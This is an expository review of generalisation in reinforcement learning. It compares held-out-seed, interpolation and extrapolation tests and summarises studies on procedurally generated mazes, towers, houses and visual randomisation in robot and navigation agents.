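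The last option is to train on the *full set*, apart from some held-out seeds. Kirk and colleagues judge that this tests generalisation only weakly. It can show that a learning method is better at mastering the training distribution, and it guards against agents that memorise levels. But an agent can still succeed on the held-out levels through a habit or a wrong goal that works in every level the generator makes. Hard-Eight comes closest to this protocol.

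### New values, new combinations and new extremes

A more demanding test has to change what the generator does, and there are several ways to do so. Take a 3D room with a red box, in which the experimenter controls the distance from the agent's start to the box and the brightness of the lamp. In training, the lamp is usually at 80 to 100% of full brightness, and the box is then 2 to 6 metres away. Some training rooms are dimmer, down to 40%, but in those the box is never more than 3 metres away. The trained agent could face any of these tests:

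- **Interpolation:** the box is 4.2 metres away and the lamp is at 90%. The agent may never have met these exact values, but they lie inside the ranges it trained on.
- **Combinatorial interpolation:** the box is 4.2 metres away and the lamp is at 70%. The agent has met both values, but never together.
- **Extrapolation:** the box is 8 metres away, or the lamp is at 20%. At least one value lies outside the training range.

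An agent that has learned to search only nearby when the room is dim would pass the interpolation test but fail the combinatorial one. Kirk and colleagues expect extrapolation to be harder still, and see no reason why a standard reinforcement learning method should respond correctly to values that were absent from training. If a factor has no natural order, any value missing from training counts as extrapolation. Wallpaper pattern is one such factor, since no pattern lies between bricks and stripes.

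If the generator accepts only a seed, the experimenter cannot set up these tests separately. The seed starts the sequence of random numbers that decides every factor at once, so seed 1001 does not produce a room halfway between those of seeds 1000 and 1002. Nor can the experimenter choose a seed to dim a room without changing anything else. A set of held-out seeds will include plenty of interpolation and perhaps an occasional new combination, but a single score will average over all of them.

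*C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) describes this problem in Procgen, where a level's number doesn't indicate what the level contains. Users can choose easy or hard mode, but they can't set details such as the number of lanes in the road-crossing game Leaper. Some levels in easy mode are harder than some in hard mode. Tan and colleagues rewrote the generator so that users can set more than 200 parameters across the 16 games, which made each simulation step about 10% slower.

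An experimenter could also partly separate the tests by labelling levels after generating them. They could record the distance and brightness in each room, then keep all the dim rooms with distant boxes out of training. But sorting the levels can't provide a box 8 metres away if the generator never places one beyond 6 metres. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments where a program fills in the detail and the experimenter controls the factors of interest. They give Obstacle Tower as an example, since its layouts are random but researchers can choose the visual style.

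### How much could an agent simply remember?

Held-out seeds guard against memorised levels only if different seeds give different levels, and an unrestricted generator may produce the same level from two seeds without anyone noticing. A simple calculation shows when such repeats become likely. Its factors are invented and don't model any particular benchmark.

Suppose there are M equally likely configurations, each needing different actions, and the agent has played N training episodes. The chance that one particular training episode had a different configuration from today's is 1 − 1/M. The chance that all N of them did is (1 − 1/M) to the power of N, which is close to exp(−N/M) when M is large. The chance that today's configuration is a repeat is therefore about

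1 − exp(−N/M).

Let N be ten million, roughly the number of episodes R2D3 played on each Hard-Eight task, and let every factor have ten possible values.

| Number of factors | Configurations (M) | Chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | practically 100% |
| 6 | 1 million | 99.995% |
| 7 | 10 million | 63% |
| 8 | 100 million | 9.5% |

With four randomised factors, an agent with perfect recall of its training episodes and no other ability could still get a perfect score on "new" episodes. With eight, it would have seen only about one in ten of the configurations in training, so exact recall could account for at most about 10 percentage points of a 95% success rate.

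The result of the calculation depends heavily on two generous assumptions. It assumes that the agent has unlimited memory and that it found a solution to every configuration it met, even early in training when it could do nothing right. In Zhang and colleagues' mazes with randomly assigned rewards, the agents earned only about 1.3 of 2.1 points once there were 10,000 training mazes to remember.

Two other assumptions make recall look harder than it is. The first is that every factor changes which actions are right. If four of the eight factors are colours that don't affect what the agent should do, an agent that ignores them has only 10,000 cases to learn, as in the first row of the table. The second is that all configurations are equally likely. Generators often favour some scenes, and those repeat much sooner.

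The most doubtful assumption is that a stored solution works only for an exact match. If the eight factors are positions, a solution might still work when each of them is off by at most one step. Even a configuration in the corner of the range, where every factor has a neighbour on only one side, would then have 2 to the power of 8, or 256, configurations close enough to share a solution. The agent would have met about 26 of these on average, and the chance that it met none is negligible. This small tolerance therefore raises the repeat rate from about 10% to practically 100%.

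There is some evidence that trained robots reuse movements stored from similar situations. He et al. studied a *diffusion policy*, a network that produces a movement by starting from random numbers and gradually removing the noise. When they put the cup between the positions used in the demonstrations, the arm almost exactly reproduced one of the four nearest movements instead of blending them. Shown a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy still produced a movement from its training data. He et al. suggest that such policies amount to a lookup table, which works because the robot repeatedly takes in new images and selects a new movement. They tested only policies trained to imitate small sets of demonstrations, so the finding may not apply to an agent trained on millions of episodes of its own experience. But it shows that an agent can respond to its cameras and cope with new object positions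 while still recalling stored movements.

### When the same distribution is the right test

This matters little for some purposes, such as testing a robot that will work under the conditions it trained for. The test should then use fresh draws from those conditions, and near-match recall that succeeds 97% of the time is as useful as any other method with the same success rate. Despite their criticism, Kirk and colleagues think that training on the full set and testing on held-out seeds should be the standard protocol throughout reinforcement learning. Researchers used to test agents in exactly the environment they had trained in, and few real deployments are that predictable.

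Tang and colleagues' experiments with doors show how far such a test can be trusted. Their policy succeeded in 97.27% of simulated trials drawn from the training ranges. Policies they trained on simulated copies of five real doors succeeded in 96.57% of 175 trials on the real doors. A policy trained for one door succeeded in 80.95% of 105 trials on three similar doors that it had not trained for.

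## Do agents trained on many random levels cope with new ones?

In the best-known 3D studies from 2018 to 2020, agents only partly coped with new levels. They could explore an unfamiliar maze but did not learn its layout, and they could climb a new tower as long as its decoration was familiar. Later agents trained on thousands of generated houses did better, but their success depended heavily on the kind of house they were tested in.

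### Finding the way back in a maze

Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, tested whether an agent that has found the goal in a maze remembers how to get back to it. They used DeepMind Lab, a 3D game engine for research. The agent sees the maze in first person and earns 10 points for reaching the goal. It then reappears at a start position, with the maze and the goal's location unchanged. An episode lasts 1,200 steps, so an agent that learns the route on its first visit can reach the goal many more times than one that searches again each time.

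The experiment had five stages, each with a different combination of fixed and random factors:

| Stage | Start | Goal | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| 2 | Random | Fixed | Fixed |
| 3 | Fixed | Random | Fixed |
| 4 | Random | Random | Fixed |
| 5 | Random | Random | Random |

A random start changes every time the agent reappears, while a random goal changes only between episodes.

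Dhiman and colleagues used two metrics besides reward. The *latency ratio* is the time the agent takes to find the goal for the first time, divided by the average time it takes to find it again. If the agent reaches the goal N times, at steps τ₁ to τ_N, the ratio is

(N − 1) τ₁ / (τ_N − τ₁).

An agent that reaches the goal at steps 300, 400, 500 and 600 has a ratio of 3 × 300 / 300 = 3, so its first search took three times as long as a typical return. A ratio near 1 means that having found the goal once did not help the agent return to it faster. The second metric, *distance-inefficiency*, is the distance the agent travels on its return trips divided by the approximate length of the shortest routes. A perfect navigator scores 1. This metric leaves out the first search because the agent can't take the shortest route to a goal it has not yet found.

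In stages 1 and 2, the agent took nearly the shortest route, and its latency ratio was near 1 because it had learned the goal's location in training. In stages 3 and 4, the ratio averaged above 1, so the agent was using what it had learned during the episode, although its routes were longer than necessary. In stage 5, after training on 1,000 maps, the ratio fell back to about 1.

Dhiman and colleagues conclude that the ability to use a map does not transfer to unseen maps. But they compared the five stages on ten maps that were all among the 1,000 training maps. The agent failed to use the layout even on these maps, so it seems never to have learned to do so when trained on many maps.

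Dhiman and colleagues also trained agents on 10, 100, 500 or 1,000 maps and tested them on 100 unseen ones. Average reward rose between 10 and 100 training maps, then levelled off. They suggest that the agents learned an average exploration strategy that also works in new mazes, and that 100 maps provide enough variety to learn it.

Finally, they put agents trained on 1,000 maps into two very simple mazes, each with only two routes to the goal. The agents took the shorter route 50.4% of the time in one maze and 42.6% in the other, which is no better than chance. The second figure varied by 35 percentage points either way, so it isn't evidence that the agents did worse than chance. In the first maze, the agents set off in whichever direction they were facing.

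### Climbing new towers

In Obstacle Tower, the agent must find each floor's exit to reach the next, and from floor 5 onwards it also needs keys for locked doors. Juliani and colleagues call their two tests on held-out towers "weak generalisation" (familiar visual styles) and "strong generalisation" (a new style). In a third condition, "no generalisation", they train and test the agent on the same fixed tower.

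They trained agents with PPO and with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, for 20 million steps. Some agents trained on one tower and others on 100, and all took all three tests. Fifteen employees of Unity, which made the game, also took part after practising for five minutes. The average numbers of floors completed were as follows.

| Test condition | Humans | PPO, 1 tower | PPO, 100 towers | Rainbow, 1 tower | Rainbow, 100 towers |
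|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generalisation | 15.2 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| Weak generalisation | 15.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Strong generalisation | 9.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The Rainbow agent that trained on one tower completed seven floors there but only one on new towers. Juliani and colleagues think it had memorised the way to the key and the locked door. Training on 100 towers more than tripled Rainbow's score on new ones but lowered its score on the fixed tower by about two floors. After training on 100 towers, PPO scored about the same on the fixed tower and new ones, but only because it had learned so little.

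The change of style lowered people's scores by about 40% and the better Rainbow agent's by about 76%. People in the weak and strong conditions had done almost equally well in training (12.3 and 12.0 floors), so the drop in human scores is probably not due to weaker players. The human averages are rough, though, because there were so few participants.

Longer training would have helped the agents. In *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues (2020) also used PPO, but trained for much longer, with fewer available actions and a tower of only ten floors. Their network was *feed-forward*, meaning it had no memory, and it saw only the current image and the two before it. After training on 100 towers in three styles, the agent reached about floor 8.7 on those towers and floor 6 on new towers in the same styles. In two new styles, it reached only about floor 1.

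On new towers in familiar styles, most episodes ended at floor 5, where the locked doors begin. The agent usually wandered through all the rooms it could reach until it happened to pick up the key. Like the wandering in the DeepMind Lab mazes, this works in almost any layout but wastes time.

More elaborate agents did better still. In a 2019 competition that scored agents on five hidden towers, the winner's agent reached floor 19.4 on average and the runner-up's reached floor 16, compared with about 15 for people. Pleines and colleagues report that the top four entries all used human demonstrations and that the winner, Alex Nichol, also trained a separate network to recognise things such as doors and keys. With this help, agents could cope with new layouts, but the hidden towers used the same two visual styles as the training towers, so the results don't show that these agents could handle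 a new style.

### Are the new levels just harder?

An agent may score lower on new levels because its skills transferred badly or because the levels are harder. *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (Fortunato, Tan and colleagues, 2019) also reports how people and a random agent scored on the same levels, which makes it possible to separate the two explanations.

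Their suite has 13 memory tasks, four of which involve finding a goal in a square arena. As in the DeepMind Lab mazes, the agent reappears elsewhere after reaching the goal and has to find it again, and the goal moves between episodes. In three of these tasks, agents trained in arenas of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 units. Held-out levels tested interpolation at 15 by 15 and extrapolation at 25 by 25. The fourth task used a randomly generated maze and slightly different sizes.

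The held-out levels also differed from the training levels in where the goal was. In the arena, the goal was always in the north-west or south-east quarter during training, and in one of the other two quarters on both held-out levels. In the maze, it moved from the northern half to the southern half. So even the medium level tests interpolation only in size, because the agent must also find the goal in a region where the goal never appeared during training.

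The table shows the agent with the best training score in each task.

| Task | Agent, training | Agent, medium | Agent, extra-large | Humans, training | Humans, medium | Humans, extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible goal, empty arena | 13.04 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 4.90 | 1.70 | 0.30 |
| Invisible goal, buildings | 32.10 | 2.75 | 1.17 | 17.37 | 12.40 | 4.90 |
| Visible goal, buildings | 35.95 | 25.16 | 12.54 | 23.60 | 23.50 | 14.30 |
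| Visible goal, random maze | 655.10 | 49.53 | 57.21 | 234 | 198 | 86 |

(The human training score for the maze is the average of 364 in small mazes and 104 in large ones.)

In the empty arena, where the agent can orient itself only by the sky, its score fell from 13.04 to 0.23 in the held-out medium version and 0.07 in the extra-large one. Random agents scored 0.15 and 0.03. People's scores also fell sharply, so the held-out levels were harder. But if the agent's score had fallen by the same proportion as people's, it would still have been about 4.5 in the medium arena and 0.8 in the extra-large one, so most of its loss was due to poor transfer. The comparison is weaker for the extra-large arena, because the human score there is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.30. Ten attempts would give exactly those figures if one person reached the goal three times and nobody else reached it.

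Fortunato and colleagues correct for difficulty with a *human-normalised score*:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random).

A random agent scores 0 on this scale and a person scores 100. In the empty arena, the agent's score drops from about 271 in training to about 5 at the medium size. The scale also corrects for raw scores that rise without the agent improving. In a task where the agent has to say whether it has seen an image before, one agent's raw score rose from 49.92 in training to 72.52 on the extra-large level because that level had 75 images to judge instead of 50.

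The two tasks with buildings suggest that the agents struggled when they had to search for the goal. With a visible goal, the best agent still did slightly better than people in the medium arena. With an invisible goal, the same type of agent lost more than 90% of its score, while people lost less than 30%. An agent can head for a visible goal wherever it is, but it has to search for an invisible one. In training, the goal was never in two of the arena's quarters, so the agents may have learned to ignore them. In the maze, walls hide even a visible goal until the agent is near it, which could explain the large drop there. However, the arena's size and the goal's region changed together, so these scores can't show how much each contributed.

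Goal visibility did not fully explain how well agents transferred either. Another of the team's agents had the best average score across all 13 tasks, but in the task with buildings and a visible goal, its score dropped from 32.45 on the training levels to 12.66 on new ones. Agents that do equally well in training can differ considerably in how well they transfer.

### Why does a limited set of levels invite memorisation?

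Training rewards whatever works on the training levels. If the agent can recognise each level and recall its solution, its reward doesn't favour a more general method. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent trained this way can do badly on new levels even when they come from the same distribution as the training levels.

They give the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure but which the robot may misread. In a limited set of training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. If it then reads only 70% of new maps correctly, it has learned a method that works 70% of the time in new zoos instead of the one that works 95% of the time.

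This robot's map contains the answer, so nothing is hidden from it in the usual sense. But the robot doesn't know how to read new maps, because several ways of reading them would fit all the zoos it has seen. Ghosh and colleagues treat this ignorance as if it were a hidden fact about the zoo, and call the resulting problem an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters. "Epistemic" indicates that the partial observability comes from the agent's own lack of knowledge.

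To state this formally, let D be the agent's training experience, and let P(M | D) be the probability that M is the true environment, given D. The expected return of a policy π in testing is then

E[J_M(π)], averaged over environments M drawn from P(M | D).

If the probabilities assigned before training were right, a good policy has to do well on average across all the environments that are still possible after training. Ordinary training instead optimises the policy for the training levels, as if they identified the true environment.

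The difference matters most when an agent can try again. In one experiment, an agent had to name the type of clothing in a picture and lost a point for every wrong guess until it got the answer right. An agent trained with DQN kept repeating the same wrong guess on new pictures. Agents that guessed at random after a first mistake, or moved on to the next most likely answer, did better on new pictures, although they performed the same in training.

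If an agent can't remember its earlier guesses, its best strategy is to choose answers at random, each with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct. If two answers are 64% and 36% likely, it should pick them 57% and 43% of the time. An agent that always picked the more likely answer would keep guessing wrong on 36% of the pictures.

Similarly, in Obstacle Tower, Pleines and colleagues' agent sometimes got caught on the corner of a door and kept walking forward. They suspect their training schedule made the agent's choices too predictable. An agent with memory could in principle detect that it isn't moving and try something else.

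Ghosh and colleagues also tested a remedy on Procgen's two-dimensional games. They trained four policies on overlapping subsets of the training levels and penalised each one for disagreeing with a combined policy, to discourage solutions that work only on one subset's levels. With 200 training levels, the combined policy clearly beat PPO on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the game Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of its untrained starting policy, while the combined policy did not deteriorate in this way.

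### How many levels are enough?

The simplest remedy is to train on more levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* measured the effect in CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game in which the agent must reach a coin, and in randomly generated mazes. The agents solved the following percentages of levels.

| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new | Mazes, training | Mazes, new |
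|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

Training on enough levels closed the gap, but the mazes required many more levels than CoinRun. The number required also depends on the agent. A smaller, older network trained on 4,000 CoinRun levels solved 78.4% of new ones, compared with 95.9% for the network in the table.

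Adding levels can even raise the training score. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, agents averaged 14.0 points on their training levels with 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600, and 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Agents can probably memorise 100 levels, do worse when there are too many to memorise, and recover once they learn skills that work on all of them.

Dhiman and colleagues' 1,000 mazes were not many by these standards. But adding more might not have been enough, since their agents did not use the layout even in mazes they had trained on.

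The ProcTHOR houses provide a similar test in 3D. Deitke and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated houses to find objects of a named type, such as a bed, using only a camera. They trained every agent until it succeeded in 80% of its training episodes, so training scores did not vary with the number of houses. They then tested the agents in four sets of scenes that the generator had not produced: houses designed by 3D artists (ArchitecTHOR), single rooms (AI2-iTHOR), apartments with distinctive wall panels (RoboTHOR) and scans of real buildings (HM3D).

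| Training houses | ArchitecTHOR | RoboTHOR | AI2-iTHOR | HM3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3% | 8.5% | 28.7% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 18.6% | 20.9% | 42.0% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 17.2% | 33.1% | 53.0% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 27.0% | 44.5% | 64.9% | 9.7% |

Success rose with every increase in the number of training houses on RoboTHOR and AI2-iTHOR, but on HM3D, training on 10,000 houses worked no better than training on 100. More houses from one generator make an agent better at handling what that generator varies, and HM3D's scans seem to differ from the generated houses in other ways.

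The team's main agent, which also trained with randomised materials, showed the same contrast. It succeeded in 55.0% of RoboTHOR episodes without any training there, compared with 47.0% for the previous best agent, which had trained on RoboTHOR's own scenes. On HM3D, the team's agent succeeded in only 9.0% of episodes, while the leading competitors reached 52 to 54%. After further training on HM3D's scenes, it reached 53.0%.

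### More levels or more kinds of level?

*Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, 2026) shows that an endless supply of levels helps little if they are all of one kind. The researchers trained simulated robots to reach a goal without hitting anything. The simulator is two-dimensional, and the robots sense obstacles with a laser scanner, not vision. Four map generators produced open spaces with scattered obstacles, mazes, networks of irregular passages, and layouts built from tiles, such as warehouses and caves. The maps changed throughout training. The researchers then tested each robot on 1,000 maps from each generator.

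| Trained on | Open spaces | Mazes | Passages | Tiles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open spaces | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Mazes | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% | 66.8% |
| Passages | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Tiles | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.1% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

A robot trained in open spaces solved 99.5% of new maps of that type but crashed in almost every maze. Testing it only on held-out seeds from its own generator would have missed this failure. Training on harder maps did not guarantee better transfer, since robots trained in mazes did worst on the tile layouts. Robots trained on all four types did almost as well on each type as robots trained on that type alone.

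Recent 3D work also suggests that more varied training scenes help. *Collision-Free Humanoid Traversal in Cluttered Indoor Scenes* (2026) tested walking robots in 30 artist-designed rooms they had not trained in. Adding generated obstacles to the training rooms improved success, and the main gains came from tighter and more complex scenes. *Habitat-GS* (2026) trained navigation agents that differed only in their mix of training scenes. Those trained without photorealistic scenes did worst in realistic-looking ones.

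*Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) trained robots to handle objects in up to 50 generated scenes, using a fixed amount of computing. As the number of scenes grew, success fell on the training scenes but rose substantially on unseen ones, so measuring only training success would have made variety look harmful.

Developers are now increasing the number of scenes as well as episodes. *NavGen* (2026), which uses image and video generators to produce 400,000 navigation episodes, argues that adding routes through the same few scenes does little for generalisation. *Robostral Navigate* (2026) describes a navigation system trained on about 2.4 million expert routes through 350,000 simulated scenes, including offices, homes, shops and outdoor spaces. That is 35 times as many scenes as ProcTHOR's 10,000 houses, with an average of about seven routes per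 scene.

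## What do changes of colour, material and lighting test?

Changing a level's colours, materials or lighting tests whether an agent can cope with a new look when the layout stays the same. The walls, the goal and the agent's starting position don't move, so the actions that worked before still work. If the agent fails, it may be unable to make out something in the new image, such as a doorway, or it may have learned to link a particular appearance with an action, such as turning left at the blue wall. A more varied set of training scenes usually changes both look and layout, so it's hard to tell which of the two an agent struggles with.

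Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, give a short proof of this for agents without memory. In the notation of contexts, repainting changes the observation φ(s, c) but not the starting states, transitions or rewards. If each state produces a single image, the agent's choice of action in state s is

π_c(a | s) = π(a | φ(s, c)).

They show that running the agent in a level with look c produces the same distribution of states and actions as running π_c in the underlying task. So if an agent succeeds in 90% of grey rooms and 40% of otherwise identical brick rooms, the whole difference comes from the agent acting differently in the same underlying states.

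A failure counts against the agent only if the new image still contains the information the agent needs. Even a perfect agent can't find a box in a pitch-dark room. The changed colour must also not be part of the task. In Push Blocks, for example, repainting the sensor changes which block the agent has to push.

### New wallpaper in a familiar maze

In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of repainting a small 3D maze in DeepMind Lab. An agent had 90 seconds to collect a goal object as often as possible. Each collection earned ten points and moved the object to a random place. Agents trained in one fixed layout and were then tested in the same layout with 36 new combinations of wall and floor styles. The scores are averages over ten such layouts.

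| Agent | Looks seen in training | Score, familiar look | Score, new looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 352.5 | 55.4 |
| PPO with randomised styles | 16 | – | 218.3 |
| PPO with a random network layer | 1 | 368.0 | 358.2 |

Plain PPO lost 84% of its score, although the maze was small enough that an agent could do well just by exploring and recognising the goal. Training with 16 combinations of styles helped, but the random layer helped more, even with a single look in training. (The gap between those two methods is less certain, because their scores had standard deviations of 99 and 82 points.)

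The random layer works like this:

1. At the start of each training iteration, the program draws random weights for an extra layer in front of the agent's network. This layer replaces each pixel with a random weighted mix of the colour values in the 3-by-3 patch around it. About one time in ten, it leaves the image unchanged.
2. The agent plays using the altered images. A wall's colour may change completely from one iteration to the next, but its outline stays in the same place.
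3. PPO updates the agent's network from the rewards. The network also processes the unaltered images, and training penalises any difference between its internal responses to the two versions.
4. The program draws new weights, and the process repeats.

The quantity that training minimises is

L = L_policy + β ‖h(f(s)) − h(s)‖²,

where L_policy is the usual reinforcement learning loss, f(s) is the altered image, h is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, and β is 0.002. In testing, the agent processes ten randomly altered copies of each image and averages the resulting action probabilities.

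Lee and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on photographs of bright dogs and dark cats. It then classified only 40.3% of dark dogs and bright cats correctly, so it had largely learned to go by brightness. With the random layer, which breaks the link between brightness and animal, it got 84.4% right.

The layer can also remove useful information about colour. Lee and colleagues expect it to fail when good and bad objects have the same shape and differ only in colour. Their agent did well in a version of CoinRun with gold coins to collect and silver coins to avoid, but they note that it could use other cues, such as location. Since the layout was fixed, the agent may have remembered where the good coins were without telling gold from silver. An agent should still be able to match a key to a door of the same colour, because the layer alters identical colours in the same way.

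### What were the robot arms looking at?

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, used held-out tests to find which cues agents rely on. They trained agents on two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, to reach a red ball in a random position. Some agents trained with the simulator's default visuals. Others trained with domain randomisation, which gave everything except the ball new colours and textures at every time step. Some agents in each group also received joint readings, so they could work out the arm's position without the camera.

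The table shows the percentage of targets the agents reached in the default scene and after changes that none of them had trained with.

| Agent | Default scene | Yellow ball added | Red cube added | Dim light | Camera moved 20 cm | Invisible robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, default visuals | 100 | 99 | 78 | 47 | 1 | 0 |
| Fetch, default visuals, joint readings | 100 | 88 | 24 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
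| Fetch, randomised | 98 | 97 | 91 | 89 | 9 | 0 |
| Fetch, randomised, joint readings | 100 | 100 | 96 | 98 | 15 | 2 |
| Jaco, default visuals | 100 | 28 | 27 | 87 | 39 | 0 |
| Jaco, default visuals, joint readings | 100 | 45 | 26 | 59 | 40 | 0 |
| Jaco, randomised | 65 | 64 | 64 | 47 | 14 | 1 |
| Jaco, randomised, joint readings | 99 | 99 | 97 | 44 | 36 | 92 |

The Jaco agents trained with default visuals seem to have been looking for anything with a lot of red in it. A yellow ball, whose colour is a mix of red and green light, cut their success to 28% and 45%. With a blue ball, they still reached 72% and 91% of targets. The Fetch agent with default visuals and joint readings mostly ignored the yellow ball but was distracted by the red cube, so it was identifying the target by colour, not shape. These agents had little reason to learn more than that, because training never included a second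 object that they could confuse with the target.

A second test casts doubt on domain randomisation's apparent success in solving this problem. Dai and colleagues tested the best agent of each kind with the cube in nine different positions. The randomised Jaco agent with joint readings reached 46% of targets, compared with 97% in the main test. Because the results varied little between positions, they conclude that the cube's position hardly matters. However, the large difference between the two tests suggests that the main test was too easy, and it's unclear how well these agents could tell a ball from a cube.

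Making the robot invisible made seven of the eight kinds of agent fail almost completely. This is unsurprising for the four without joint readings, since the image no longer showed where the arm was. The other three had joint readings but may still have relied on seeing the arm, though Dai and colleagues can't rule out that the unfamiliar image disrupted them instead. Only the randomised Jaco agent with joint readings could manage without seeing the robot.

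The randomised Jaco agent without joint readings reached almost all targets with randomised visuals but only 65% in the plain default scene. Dai and colleagues had expected the random visuals to cover such a simple scene, and suggest that the agent had overfitted to the randomisation.

### One visual factor at a time

KAGE-Bench uses a simpler, two-dimensional platform game in which the agent runs to the right and jumps. It has 34 pairs of training and test settings, and the two settings in each pair differ in exactly one visual parameter. Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO agents ten times for each pair and grouped the results by the type of change.

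| What changes | Success, training look | Success, new look | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as hue or contrast | 83% | 11% | 86.8% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% | 80.5% |
| Colour of the platforms | 86% | 32% | 62.8% |
| Background | 90% | 42% | 53.3% |
| Distracting figures | 81% | 56% | 30.9% |
| Look of the agent's own character | 76% | 60% | 21.1% |

With the filters on, agents covered only about 12% less distance, so they still ran but rarely got far enough to succeed. They succeeded much less often than a policy that always runs right and jumps without using the image, which succeeds 59% of the time. That policy earns a far worse return, however, because jumping is penalised.

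Effects within each group varied widely around these averages. Adding seven figures with the same shape and colour as the agent's character reduced success by 92%, while in another pair, a mix of 27 kinds of character had no effect. When agents trained on a black background were tested on purple, lime and indigo ones, their success fell by 99%. The drop was only 19% for agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds, so even a little variety in training helped agents generalise much better.

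The order of the factors depends partly on how strong each change was, and it's hard to say whether shifting every hue by 180 degrees is a bigger change than adding a distracting figure. Cherepanov and colleagues also chose the pairs after trying many settings on the same type of agent, and they warn against treating the order as a universal ranking.

### Repainted houses and pretrained vision

Lighting mattered much less in a 3D experiment with a similar design. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) trained eight types of agent to find an object, such as a bed, in five ProcTHOR houses. Each agent trained in one house and was then tested in versions of it with the same floor plan, goal location and start poses. New wall, floor and ceiling materials lowered average success from 94% to 66%. Success was 92% with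 new lighting and 94% with extra clutter. The lighting change was mild, though, shifting the image's colours by only about five levels on a 255-level scale.

Small changes to the image can still greatly reduce an agent's success. The PPO agent had learned to find one particular bed or fridge, so replacing only the goal object with another of the same type cut its success from 94% to 58%, even though the colours shifted by only about one level.

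Four of the agent types used *pretrained vision models*, networks already trained on large collections of images. The agent learns only how to act on the network's output. This table shows success for some of the agents when clutter, lighting, sky, objects and surfaces all changed together. In the table, MAE and DINOv2 are pretrained vision models, and TD-MPC2 is a method that learns to predict the consequences of its actions and plans ahead.

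| Agent | Training house | Everything changed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 94% | 29% |
| PPO with MAE | 92% | 25% |
| PPO with DINOv2 | 92% | 66% |
| TD-MPC2 | 99% | 51% |
| TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 | 99% | 83% |

DINOv2 helped both kinds of agent, but MAE did not, so pretraining doesn't guarantee robustness. The results also show why testing one factor at a time isn't enough. PPO lost 64 percentage points when all the changes were made together, less than the 94 points its losses from the separate changes add up to. TD-MPC2 lost 45 points, more than its separate losses' total of 34.

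Pretrained vision seems to help most when the test changes something that never varied in training. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated arm to pick up objects from a table. New objects in slightly different positions lowered the agents' scores by only 4.7% on average, and agents with pretrained vision did worse than one trained from scratch. When the table also changed from light to darker wood, the agent trained from scratch scored below a random policy and tended to look away from the table. The best pretrained agent, which used DINOv2 with only the last quarter of the layers adjusted during training, lost 28% of its score. Adjusting the whole network removed the benefit, apparently because the network lost much of what it had learned from photographs.

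Success rates can miss some of the ways that visual changes worsen an agent's performance. In *NavTrust* (2026), a benchmark that degrades the inputs of navigation agents, low light changed the success rate of one agent, VLFM, by at most a couple of percentage points. But agents that succeeded with degraded images typically took longer routes.

An agent needs to ignore irrelevant visual changes but still respond to those that affect its task. In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) train for both in simulated robot manipulation. For each camera image, they make one copy with a different background and no distracting objects, and another in which the target object has moved. Training penalises the robot for changing its action on the first copy and rewards it for changing its action on the second. Under unseen visual changes and object positions, this raised average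 success over PPO by 16.6 percentage points for one robot model and 9.1 for another. It also helped with new lighting, although the altered copies did not include lighting changes.

### Passing without understanding the layout

If an agent needs its camera to do a task and still succeeds after every surface is given a new colour and texture, it can get the visual information it needs from surfaces it has never seen. This means it isn't just recognising the level by its original appearance, though it may still have learned only one layout.

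Srivastava and colleagues tested agents from 25 start poses outside the training set, which made simple replay difficult, but the goal never moved. They acknowledge that agents may have partly memorised its location and used the wall surfaces to locate themselves. Some of the drop after repainting could therefore come from losing landmarks. Because the goal was fixed, 83% success in a repainted house is also no evidence that an agent could find the bed in a different house.

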